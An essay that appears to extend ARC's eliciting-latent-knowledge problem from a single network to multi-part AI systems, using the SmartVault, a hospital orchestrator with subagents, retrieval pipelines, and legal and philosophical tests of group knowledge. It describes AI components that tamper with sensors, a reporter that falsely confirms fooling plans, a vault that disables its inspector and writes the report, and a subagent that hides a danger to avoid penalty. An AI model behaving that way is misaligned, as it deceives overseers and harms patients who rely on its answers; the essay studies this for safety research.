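# Eliciting latent knowledge from whole AI systems

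## The original problem, and AI systems made of several parts

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows about things that the person asking cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping powerful AI in line with what people want, posed the problem in December 2021. A fact is "latent" when the person asking cannot observe it, even if some part of the AI has it in plain form.

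ARC posed the problem for a single trained neural network. Many of the AI systems that people now use combine several models with search tools, stored documents and ordinary program code. In such a system, the relevant fact may be in a component that does not write the answer. Only part of ARC's worry applies to these systems, and that part is easiest to see in ARC's own example.

### The SmartVault

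*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate all the actuators, so an AI operates them. A trained network, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether the outcome in such forecasts looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then runs through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

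Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast. A diamond appears on the screen at the end whether a sequence stops a burglar, swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, and the search cannot tell these apart. The search, which Christiano and colleagues let the reader picture as brute force, picks whatever rates highly. A good enough deception rates highly, so the search can pick one without malice or understanding.

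To forecast correctly what a hacked camera will show after a theft, the predictor has to take the hacking into account somewhere in its calculation. If it accounted for the theft but not the hack, it would forecast an empty pedestal. A predictor that missed both would forecast the right video by luck, but would go wrong on clumsier plans. This is the sense in which the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues gave informal criteria for "knows" but no formal definition, and kept to cases where they thought nobody would dispute the word. The knowledge is in the predictor's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, but the owner sees only the video.

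ARC thought the obvious response, installing more cameras, was sensible but did not want to rely on it, because it might fail against a sufficiently capable planner and because it puts the owner in an arms race with her own security system. Even a human inspector counts as one more sensor. ARC worried most about a case in which the vault, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

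### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's alternative was to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which would draw on the same internal computation and answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for the owner to reject a plan, even if she didn't understand how the tampering worked.

The reporter is difficult to train because nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases, where people watching the video misjudge what happened. So the natural strategy is to train on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, its attempts at tampering are obvious, people answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to match their answers. One then hopes that the reporter stays honest when the AI's plans become too clever for people to follow.

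Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator works out what a human evaluator would conclude and reports that, even if the predictor's knowledge contradicts it.

To make this difference precise, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. A Bayes net can be used to calculate how likely each value of a variable is, given what has been observed. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and looks up which of the human's options covers that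 spot. The human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor and runs the human's reasoning on them.

Let *v* be everything a human labeller sees (the footage and the actions), *z* the predictor's internal state and *q* a question. The human simulator computes *S(v, q)*, the answer a person would give after seeing *v*. The direct translator computes *T(z, q)*, the answer that follows from *z*. The labels come from people who saw *v*, so *S* matches them on every training example. On the easy examples, those people and the predictor are both right, so *T* matches the labels too. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, and adding more examples of the same kind does not change this. If the labellers make even occasional mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes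 and the direct translator does not.

They come apart only where it matters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* has a pair of worlds that look identical on camera:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond still there?" | Direct translator: "Is the diamond still there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
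| A thief took it and the camera is hacked | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

A human simulator does not help the owner. The search still favours plans that fool people, and the reporter's answers now falsely confirm that those plans work.

None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already understands the scene, but they claimed that nothing in the training guarantees it.

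### Why ARC wanted an answer for the worst case

That claim was enough for ARC to reject the strategy, because ARC wanted one that works in the worst case, whatever a network has learned. Its researchers looked for such a strategy by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable network for which the proposal yields a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers despite knowing better. One coherent counterexample defeats the proposal, however improbable the network. ARC chose this strict rule because it feared that a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people might work for years and then fail quickly, with little warning. ARC also required that a solution add only a small amount of computation to what developers would need to train the AI without it.

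The breaker won several rounds. In one, the builder proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage with what she really did. The human simulator described above now fails, but a better one, which draws the best conclusions available in human concepts, still fits all her labels. In another, the builder proposes that AI assistants teach people new science until they can follow the vault's plans. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, might pick up some knowledge far more easily than anyone could explain it.

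Penalising complicated reporters can favour the direct translator, but only until the predictor grows too large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. The human stays the same, so the simulator's size does too, but the dictionary grows with the predictor, and past some point the human simulator is the simpler of the two. A penalty on computing time did better, since the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. ARC left open whether some clever set of training examples could make the time penalty work.

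In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and, its staff reported, awarded $274,000. In one winning proposal, a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes him one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and no viewer could notice. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. This suggests penalising reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes. ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the internal state but greatly changes the world it describes,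 so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change sharply.

*ARC's first technical report*, the short post in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The counterexamples are different ways that mapping can go wrong. They do not prove that no mapping can be learned, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution. They also involve systems very different from any that one could test. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor wrote that ELK made sense as philosophy but that they had trouble translating it into experiments on current models.

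ARC has since moved to a narrower aim. In *Competing with sampling*, it proposes to work out what a network will output by analysing its inner workings, and to do so better than one could by running it on random inputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the strand closest to the hacked camera, which would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as "mostly on the back burner". Christiano, who now leads ARC, puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than 50, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

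### From one network to several components

The SmartVault consists of a predictor, a model of human judgment and a search procedure, rather than a single network. The predictor "knows" about the tampering, but the model of human judgment approves the plan and the search procedure selects it. In that respect the SmartVault is already an AI system, meaning one or more models and the tools, memory and code that work with them to produce a result. A component is any part of the system that receives, stores, transforms or passes on information.

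Christiano and colleagues addressed this in a footnote. They wrote that a more realistic planner than brute force would use additional learned models, and that "in practice we would care about ELK for each of them". They left the complication out because they did not think it changed the basic picture. For tampering, that seems right, since each additional network could contain hidden knowledge in its activations and would need a reporter. A later footnote extends the problem to any system that gradient descent has trained and that has acquired knowledge useful for lowering its loss.

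The original problem fits the systems that people now build less well. ARC's formal statement starts from a model *M* and a loss that training minimises. A solution is a modified *M* that needs about as much compute to run, does about as well on the original loss, and can also answer questions. It must never answer a question *Q* with an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer *A′*. This assumes a single trained model. A system that joins a search engine to four model runs may have no overall loss. Different companies may have trained its models, and a programmer wrote the code that connects them. For such a system, it is unclear what "it" refers to in "it knows".

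Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI system whether one of her patients can take co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that contains a sulfonamide, for a bladder infection. Somewhere in the patient's file is an old letter recording a severe allergic reaction to a sulfonamide. The right answer is no. Between the question and the answer, the work passes through these components:

| Component | Its part in the medical question |
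|---|---|
| Orchestrator | A model run that divides the question in two and gives each half to a subagent |
| Retriever | Searches the hospital's documents and returns passages |
| Records subagent | A model run that reads passages from the patient's file and reports back |
| Drug subagent | A model run that reads passages about the antibiotic and reports back |
| Answering component | The model that drafts answers from the two reports; the doctor reads one of its drafts |
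| Verifier | Scores the drafts |
| Harness | The code around the models, which decides what text each one receives and what to keep |

One model can fill more than one of these roles, and often the orchestrator also writes the answer. But each model run works only from the text that the harness gives it, so the answering component has only a paragraph about the patient's file to work from.

The system can lose the letter at almost any handoff between its parts. The retriever may rank it eighth when the harness passes on only the top five passages. The records subagent may read it along with sixty other pages and report that it found no reason to avoid the drug. Or the letter may make it into one draft, which the verifier scores highest, but the harness sends out a different draft because most of the drafts agreed with each other. In each case the doctor reads that the patient can have the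 drug, even though the system contained, in plain English, the sentence that would have stopped her.

### Two gaps

That sentence appears in an intermediate state, which is anything that exists between the question and the final answer: retrieved passages, scores, messages between models, written reasoning, activations. If the harness keeps a log, a stored record of those states, someone can read the letter there without decoding a neural network. The gap here is that one component has the information in readable form, but the component or person who needed it did not get it.

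Suppose, in a different kind of case, that the records subagent reads four years of the patient's blood results. They contain a pattern that no specialist would recognise but that shows the patient's kidneys are about to fail, and the network's activations track it. The model would forecast next month's results well if someone asked it to. Yet neither its report nor its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, mentions kidneys. The log contains the raw blood results, but nobody who reads them would notice anything unusual. Even if the harness completed the log by storing the activations too, the doctor would be no better off, because somebody would still have to turn several million numbers into a statement about kidneys. A direct translator would do this, but trying to train one might produce a human simulator instead.

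The SmartVault problem is entirely of the same kind as the kidney example. A full record of everything readable in the system would include action sequences that no person can follow, forecast videos that show a diamond in every frame, and excellent ratings. No component failed to pass anything on. Some researchers use the name ELK only for this situation. EleutherAI, a research group, writes in *Interpreting Across Time* of eliciting latent knowledge "inside the model's activations". Under that usage, the allergy letter is a failure to pass information between components, not an ELK problem.

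The narrow usage is reasonable because the two problems have little in common in their remedies. A hospital can fix the handling of the letter with a better harness, a longer list of passages, or a rule that subagents must quote any allergy they come across. To fix the kidney problem, it would need a research result that ARC looked for and did not find. Someone who confuses the two will either treat a lost letter as a deep problem about machine minds or treat a good log as a solution to ELK.

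But the doctor is in the same position in both stories. She asked a question whose answer she could not check, and what she read left out relevant information that the system contained. The boundary between the two cases is also somewhat blurry. A log may run to tens of thousands of pages, and whoever opens it has to know to look for an allergy. If the doctor asks another model to find anything important in the log, she is again relying on a report she cannot check, though she could in principle read the log herself. Even readable text in a log may be a poor guide to what the model that wrote it was computing.

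When an AI system gives a bad answer despite having better information somewhere inside it, we can ask whether the system knew, whether a complete log would have shown it, and what remains of the original problem once someone has read the log. The log settles nearly everything about the allergy letter, provided that someone reads the right page, but almost nothing about the kidneys. It is still hard to say whether the system knew about the allergy, because if the harness cut the letter from the list of passages, no model ever read it.

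## When a system counts as knowing something

The allergy letter is an awkward case for deciding what a system knew, because perhaps no model ever read it. In a version without that difficulty, the same doctor asks whether another patient can take drug Y. The records subagent reads in the patient's file that he already takes drug X. The drug subagent reads last week's bulletin from the hospital pharmacy, which warns that Y is dangerous for anyone who takes X. The bulletin is too recent for any of the models to have learned of the danger in training.

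The records subagent therefore has no reason to single out X and reports healthy kidneys and no allergies. The drug subagent has no information about what the patient takes and reports the usual dose and common side effects of Y. The answering component reads both reports and tells the doctor to go ahead.

In the case of the two drugs, whether the system knew that Y was dangerous for this patient depends on which test of knowledge is used. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, asked the same kind of question about processors in a computer network and thought it had no single correct answer. For some purposes, they wrote, a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in its database. For others, it is enough that the processor could deduce the fact from the information it has. Lawyers and philosophers have added further tests.

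### Adding up what the parts hold

Under the simplest test, an organisation knows the sum of what its members know. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) upheld a criminal conviction after the trial judge had told the jury to apply this test.

American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller at one branch several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single sum of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a crime only if it was willful, so the prosecution had to show that the bank knew of its duty to report.

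The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew several cheques together required a report. The first was that any one employee knew it in the course of the job. The jury also had to look at the bank as an institution, whose knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if Employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B a second and C a third, the bank knew all three.

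The bank objected that the instruction invited the jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. It argued that a company does not know a fact if one office has half of it and another office has the other half. Bownes disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". He reasoned that companies divide their operations into small pieces, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what its employees know about the pieces, whether or not the people who handle one piece know what the others are doing.

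The case supports adding up employees' knowledge less strongly than that phrase suggests. The judge let the jury add up what employees knew about the reporting rule, but the withdrawals needed no such adding up, since each took place in front of one teller. A former teller also testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". And the jury had to find willfulness too, either in an employee or in the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations. However, it acquitted McDonough and both head tellers on trial, so it is hard to say how much the verdict depended on adding up knowledge.

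A different appeals court later refused to add together what separate employees knew. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in such recycling. A jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted sixty false claims for payment, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million. The trial judge had told the jurors to treat what the employees knew as one collective pool of information.

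Judge Tatel (2010) held in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* that this instruction was a mistake. It allowed the jury to find that the company lied knowingly even if no individual was aware of both the government contract and the conflicting work. The jury could do so even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts, which would turn a failure of communication into fraud. The court threw out the judgment on the false claims and ordered a new trial. It had already expressed doubts about pooling different people's states of mind in 1996 and 2009, as had another appeals court in 2003.

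Tatel did not think this would let companies use their structure to escape liability. The statute on false claims counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so a plaintiff may be able to prove one of those if a company's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false. He distinguished the bank's case partly on this ground, and partly because the bank's intent had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

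Under the bank instruction, the hospital's system knew that Y was dangerous for the patient, because one subagent had half of the fact and another had the rest. Under Tatel's approach, it knew only if it missed the connection through deliberate ignorance or recklessness. That would depend on who decided that each subagent should send back one short paragraph, and whether anyone had noticed the risk. This is probably the more useful question after an accident, but the answer is about the people who built and ran the system, and does not settle what the system itself knew.

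Philosophers have had a similar dispute about groups of people. In Alexander Bird's 2010 paper *Social Knowing*, a scientist publishes a discovery in a journal few people read. Years later, he has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then a researcher in another field needs the result, finds it through an index and uses it. Bird argues that science knew the result throughout, including the years when no living person did, because the paper was available to anyone who needed it. This goes further than the bank instruction, which covered only what employees knew. By Bird's standard, even the unread allergy letter might count as something the hospital knew, if the people who needed it could find it.

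Jennifer Lackey, in her 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*, objects that such views separate knowledge from action. A person who knows something can properly act on it, but a community is in no position to act on a result that none of its members has any idea of. She thinks it is better to say that such a group was in a position to know, or should have known. This seems right for the hospital in the case of the two drugs. The go-ahead was a bad answer because the hospital had everything it needed to give a better one, and we can say this without claiming that the hospital already knew.

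Adding pieces of knowledge together also doesn't produce the conclusions that follow from them. Adding "he takes X" to "Y is dangerous with X" gives two sentences, neither of which is "Y is dangerous for him". The trial judge in the bank's case did not address this problem when she told the jury that separate pieces could amount to knowledge of the whole requirement. Either somebody still has to draw the conclusion, or the definition of knowledge has to include conclusions that nobody has drawn.

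### Distributed knowledge

Halpern and Moses gave a wide definition. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. In their example, one member knows a fact ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ, so together they have distributed knowledge of φ. The two-drug example has the same form. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, their 1995 textbook with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, develops the idea at length.

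The formal version starts from a list of the states that the world, including the system, might be in. In each state, every member of the group has a view, which is the information available to that member. Two states are indistinguishable to a member whose view is the same in both. The definitions are then:

- K_i φ, "member *i* knows φ", is true in a state *s* if φ is true in every state that *i* cannot distinguish from *s*.
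- D_G φ, "group *G* has distributed knowledge of φ", is true in *s* if φ is true in every state that no member of *G* can distinguish from *s*.

A member knows more when it can rule out more states. The group can rule out a state if any member can, so the states still possible for the group are those that every member considers possible.

Four states are enough for the example with two drugs. Let A be the records subagent and B the drug subagent. A's view shows whether the patient takes X, and B's view shows whether Y is dangerous with X. Let φ be the claim that Y is dangerous for this patient.

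| State | Patient takes X | Y is dangerous with X | φ | States open to A | States open to B | States open to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*1 (actual) | Yes | Yes | True | *s*1, *s*2 | *s*1, *s*3 | *s*1 |
| *s*2 | Yes | No | False | *s*1, *s*2 | *s*2, *s*4 | *s*2 |
| *s*3 | No | Yes | False | *s*3, *s*4 | *s*1, *s*3 | *s*3 |
| *s*4 | No | No | False | *s*3, *s*4 | *s*2, *s*4 | *s*4 |

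In the actual state, *s*1, A cannot rule out *s*2, where φ is false, so K_A φ is false. B cannot rule out *s*3, where φ is also false, so K_B φ is false. But A can rule out *s*3 and B can rule out *s*2, which leaves only *s*1. Since φ is true in *s*1, D_G φ is true, and the group has distributed knowledge of a danger that neither subagent knows about.

In the other rows, Y is safe for the patient, and at least one subagent can work that out alone. In *s*2 the drug subagent knows it, because Y is safe in both *s*2 and *s*4. In *s*3 the records subagent knows it, and in *s*4 both do. The only state in which neither subagent knows whether Y is safe is the one in which Y could harm the patient.

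In principle, an orchestrator could learn something from a subagent's silence. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives an example of two mothers, each with a daughter who may be at the playground or the library. Each girl must phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other. If neither phone rings, each mother can rule out one arrangement, and together they can conclude that the girls are in the same place. Similarly, if an orchestrator could rely on each subagent to announce "Y is safe" exactly when it knew this, it could infer danger from hearing nothing. But a real subagent may well announce that it found no problem when it merely failed to find one, and then the orchestrator learns nothing from its silence about X, or is misled by it.

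Halpern and Moses order kinds of group knowledge from weakest to strongest. A fact can be distributed knowledge, known to some member, known to every member, or common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They call moving up from distributed knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is a network in deadlock, where each processor is waiting for another. The processors' combined information implies the deadlock, but no processor knows of it until a detection algorithm runs. In the hospital example, fact discovery would take one message, in which the records subagent sends the drug subagent a list of the patient's current drugs. Experiments are needed to test whether language models that are free to exchange such messages send the right ones.

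Whether the group has distributed knowledge of the danger depends on what the modeller includes in each member's view. Halpern and Moses allow a view to be anything that depends only on what the member started with, sent and received. If a subagent's view includes everything it has read, the group has distributed knowledge of the danger. If the view includes only the paragraph that the subagent sent back before its run ended, both halves are missing and the group doesn't have that knowledge. Halpern and Moses also prove that a group's distributed knowledge is the same as the knowledge of a single agent who has all the members' views at once. If those views include everything the members have read, that agent is an ideal reader of a complete log. Asking whether a complete log would have shown the danger is then almost the same as asking whether the group had distributed knowledge of it.

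What counts as known also depends on the list of states. Under this definition, a member knows something only if it is true and the member can rule out every listed state in which it is false. Hospital records are sometimes out of date. If the list included a state in which the file mentions X but the patient stopped taking it last month, the records subagent would no longer know that he takes X, because its view would be the same whether or not he had stopped. The four-state table leaves such states out, which is reasonable for an illustration but would be a large assumption about a real hospital.

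A more serious problem is that, by this definition, a member knows everything that follows from its view, however hard it would be to work out. Suppose a subagent reads a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The number has the same factors in every possible state, so the subagent counts as knowing them, although no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a lifetime. Likewise, a hospital system that has read every patient's file and every bulletin counts as knowing about every dangerous combination in the hospital, even if no part of it has compared any two lines of text.

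The inventors of these definitions knew this. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2024) quotes a 1986 paper in which Fagin, Halpern and Vardi say of knowledge in this sense that "a process cannot answer questions based on its knowledge". The notion is meant for an engineer reasoning about the system from outside. The 2024 paper opens with an invented dinner conversation in which a computer scientist describes such implicit knowledge as what a system "has, but has not computed yet". An economist asks how anyone could test for it. One could raise the subject and see what the system does, but that would create explicit knowledge, when the test was meant to detect implicit knowledge.

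This complicates eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an investigator later asks the hospital's system, "Does this patient take anything that makes Y dangerous?" The orchestrator may now send the drug list to the right place, and the system may answer correctly. The investigator then knows that the system can work out the danger when someone asks about it, but not whether any part of the system was aware of the danger when the doctor asked.

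### Ready access

A stricter test is whether the information was readily available to whoever had to act. It comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a good memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

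Clark and Chalmers set conditions on when stored information counts as a belief, so they did not mean that people believe everything in their local library. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it might be relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them as soon as he reads them. He also wrote them down because he accepted them at the time, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. Belief falls short of knowledge, but the conditions are still a useful check on loose claims that a system knows whatever is somewhere in its files.

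The hospital's system does not meet these criteria. The answering component receives two paragraphs and cannot open the passages from which the subagents wrote them. The system might meet the criteria if the harness gave the component a tool for searching everything the subagents had read, and the component ran a search before every answer and relied on the results. The component would then use that text roughly as Otto uses his notebook, and one could say that it believed the patient took X and believed that Y was dangerous with X.

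But even this would not show that it believed Y was dangerous for the patient. Otto might have a friend's nut allergy on page 12 of the notebook and a cake recipe with almonds on page 80, and still bake the cake for that friend. Ready access is a test of whether a single entry counts as a belief. It is little help in deciding whether a conclusion that follows from two entries also counts, and even people with excellent memories sometimes fail to connect two facts they remember.

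Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the idea. They argue that Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer from the notebook's connection to Otto's thinking that it is part of his thinking. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper have it only because people have conventions for reading them. By that standard, a document store does not know or believe the sentences it contains, which become part of somebody's knowledge only when a thinker reads them. Whether a language model is such a thinker is a further dispute, since one could argue that its internal states, too, get whatever meaning they have from its human-written training text.

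Robert Rupert objected to the wider view in 2004, arguing that a psychologist who groups notebooks with human memory loses more in explanation than she gains. People remember a pair of words better if they invent the link between them, for instance, and old associations interfere with new ones. Notebooks show neither effect. Rupert thinks it simpler to say that Otto's mind makes heavy use of a notebook outside it. The argument applies well to AI systems. A document store returns the exact words of a file every time, while a model that has read the file may confuse it with another, so the two fail in different ways and need different repairs. On Rupert's view, only the separate model runs could know anything, and none of them knew that the patient was at risk.

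Part of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the system. Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that people who say a model knows something sometimes mean its trained weights and sometimes the whole workflow around it, and whether the model knows it can depend on which they mean. For example, a prompt that a controlling program writes for the model is the system's own product if the program counts as part of the system, and outside help if it doesn't. Sunehag therefore fixes the boundary first and then asks how much work an answer takes.

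### Derivable within a work budget

That response also deals with the 600-digit number. Sunehag fixes a task, a standard for an acceptable answer, the state the system starts from, and a limit λ on how many symbols of extra input it may receive. Let *w*(λ) be the least work with which the system can then produce an acceptable answer, taken over all the inputs that the limit allows. If none of them leads to an acceptable answer, *w*(λ) is infinite. Relative to a work budget *b*, the system knows how to do the task if

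*w*(λ) ≤ *b*.

In one of his examples, a procedure has to find a secret string of *n* bits by trying candidates in order until a checking program accepts one. This takes 2ⁿ tries in the worst case, and each bit of the string it receives in advance halves that number. For a string of 20 bits, the procedure needs 1,048,576 tries without help and 1,024 if it receives the first ten bits. With a budget of 2,000 tries, it therefore knows how to find the string when given ten bits but not when given none. Factoring the 600-digit number would exceed any realistic budget, so a subagent that has only read the number no longer counts as knowing its factors.

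The hospital's system does not pass on the doctor's question alone, even though joining two sentences about drugs takes almost no work. Assume that the system runs the same way each time, as Sunehag does once he has fixed the random choices in a model's sampling. Then with no extra input it gives the same wrong answer however large the budget, and *w*(0) is infinite. Suppose the doctor now adds the line "Check Y against everything he takes." The orchestrator passes the list of drugs along, and the system gives the right answer after, say, 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reading and writing. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, the system therefore knows how to find the danger with that line but not without it.

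I find this the most informative verdict of the lot so far—

so an engineer at the hospital might put it, since she could add the missing line to the orchestrator's instructions that afternoon.

The test needs care with yes-or-no questions, however, because "Answer no" is also a short input that leads to the right answer. Sunehag points out that if the limit on input is generous enough, the input can contain the finished answer, which for a yes-or-no question is a single bit. A system that refuses every drug to every patient would also get this case right, without reading anything. The test could demand more than a yes or no, such as the name of the other drug and the source of the warning. It could also judge the system over a family of tasks, as Sunehag does when he defines capability. The system that always refuses is wrong in three of the four states in the table above. For models whose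 answers vary from run to run, Sunehag adds a required probability of success, so that one lucky answer in ten does not count.

The 50,000-token budget and the one-line hint are choices that the hospital's situation doesn't determine, and different choices can give a different verdict. Anyone who says that a system knew something in this sense should therefore state both the budget and the length of the hint.

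### Use in guiding behaviour

All of the tests so far allow a system to know things that don't affect what it does. The economist in Belardinelli and Schipper's dialogue prefers explicit knowledge because it affects decisions and one can therefore look for it in behaviour.

In their 2024 paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for when a pattern in a language model's activations counts as a belief. The pattern should be accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat a claim and its negation as both likely. It should be uniform, meaning that the model marks a claim about drugs as true in the same way as a claim about geography. And the model should use it, so that changing the pattern changes what the model does.

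Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about representations inside one network, and not all of their criteria apply to a system of several. Two subagents can have contradictory representations of the same patient without either of them being incoherent. The criterion of use is easier to apply. Given a good log, an engineer could run the system perhaps fifty times with the line about X in the patient's file and fifty times without it, then do the same with the warning in the bulletin. If the system gives the go-ahead just as often in every version, neither fact influenced the answer. She would find this result in the example. No component had represented the danger to this patient, and the system acted as if there were none, so by this test it did not know about the danger.

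This test is also the closest to what ARC meant. The SmartVault's predictor knows about the hacked camera in the sense that the hack affects its forecast, regardless of what the reporter later outputs.

Comparing final answers is not enough to apply the test, though. Suppose the records subagent did recognise the danger, but left X out of its report because it expected a refusal to count against it. If the engineer deletes X from the file, the report and the final answer stay the same, so the comparison can't distinguish complete concealment from ignorance. The engineer would have to look at the subagent's reasoning or activations, or find other situations that reveal the difference, as clumsier plans do for the predictor. Some researchers instead define a model's knowledge by whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones, which suits a verifier better than a pair of subagents.

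### What each test does to the problem of elicitation

The patient with failing kidneys, whose decline showed only in one subagent's activations, makes a useful comparison.

| Test | Did the system know that Y was dangerous for the patient? | Did the system know that the kidneys were failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of what the parts hold | Yes by the bank instruction; by Tatel's approach, only with recklessness or deliberate ignorance | Yes, if activations count as something a part holds |
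| Distributed knowledge | Yes | Yes, if the blood results rule out every other explanation |
| Ready access | No | No |
| Work budget | Not from the question alone; yes with a one-line hint | Yes for forecasting the results; unclear for saying what is wrong |
| Use | No | Yes, if the pattern guides its forecasts |

If a system knows only what its answering component can readily access, elicitation is easy by definition. A plain question should bring out anything the system knows, unless that component is dishonest. Under this definition, the system never knew about the kidneys, which are the difficult case, but calling that information unknown does not help the doctor.

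Under the work budget, if the task is to answer the doctor's question, a system knows the answer when some permitted input would lead it to answer correctly. Elicitation then only requires finding that input, though this can be hard when nobody can tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one. If the task is to forecast blood results, the system can know how to do it but be unable to put what it knows into words.

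Elicitation is impossible in general if knowing means distributed knowledge, which covers everything that follows from what the system has read. ARC wanted a reporter that never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Under this definition, such a reporter would have to factor 600-digit numbers on request. In the two-drug case, by contrast, one message between subagents would be enough to reach the answer. Defining the system's knowledge as the sum of what its parts hold creates the same problem if that sum includes the conclusions that follow from combining the pieces.

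The use test leaves ARC's problem about as hard as it was, because a fact can guide a network's calculations without being available to any component that writes sentences. This makes it the best of the five tests for asking whether a system knew something and failed to report it. The kidney example counts as latent knowledge under this test, provided that the pattern does guide the forecasts. The example of the two drugs does not, so the hospital should check what the orchestrator asked the records subagent to report and doesn't need to look for a model that lied.

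## A retriever that fetched the answer

An AI system can be much simpler than the hospital's and still contain an answer that the user never reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches stored text and a model writes an answer from it. Anyone can read the retrieved passages, so they don't require ELK, but ELK is still relevant to the model that reads them.

### Four places where the letter can stop

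Suppose the hospital uses a retriever instead of subagents to handle the question about co-trimoxazole. Its software has already split the patient's file into short passages. When the doctor asks her question, the retriever scores each passage for its similarity to the question. Older retrievers look for shared words and give rare words more weight. Newer ones use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever keeps the best-scoring passages, and often a slower model, the reranker, compares these with the question more closely and reorders them. The harness then copies the top *k* passages into the prompt with the question, and the answering model writes its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical setup, which splits Wikipedia into passages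 of 100 tokens, retrieves 30 for each question, reranks them and gives the model the top five.

The letter records the patient's allergy, but this information can fail to reach the doctor at four points. The letter uses the word "sulfonamide" while the question uses "co-trimoxazole", so a search for shared words may never return it. The retriever may rank the letter eighth when only the top five results are passed to the model (*k* = 5). The letter may reach the prompt, but the model may still tell the doctor to go ahead with co-trimoxazole. Or the model may take the allergy into account and recommend a different antibiotic without saying why, in which case the doctor has no reason to follow the safe recommendation and may overrule it.

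| Where the letter stops | What a complete log shows | What is left to elicit |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | A list of passages without the letter | Nothing about the letter, which the answering model never received |
| Retrieved but ranked too low | The letter, its score and its rank | Nothing about the letter, for the same reason |
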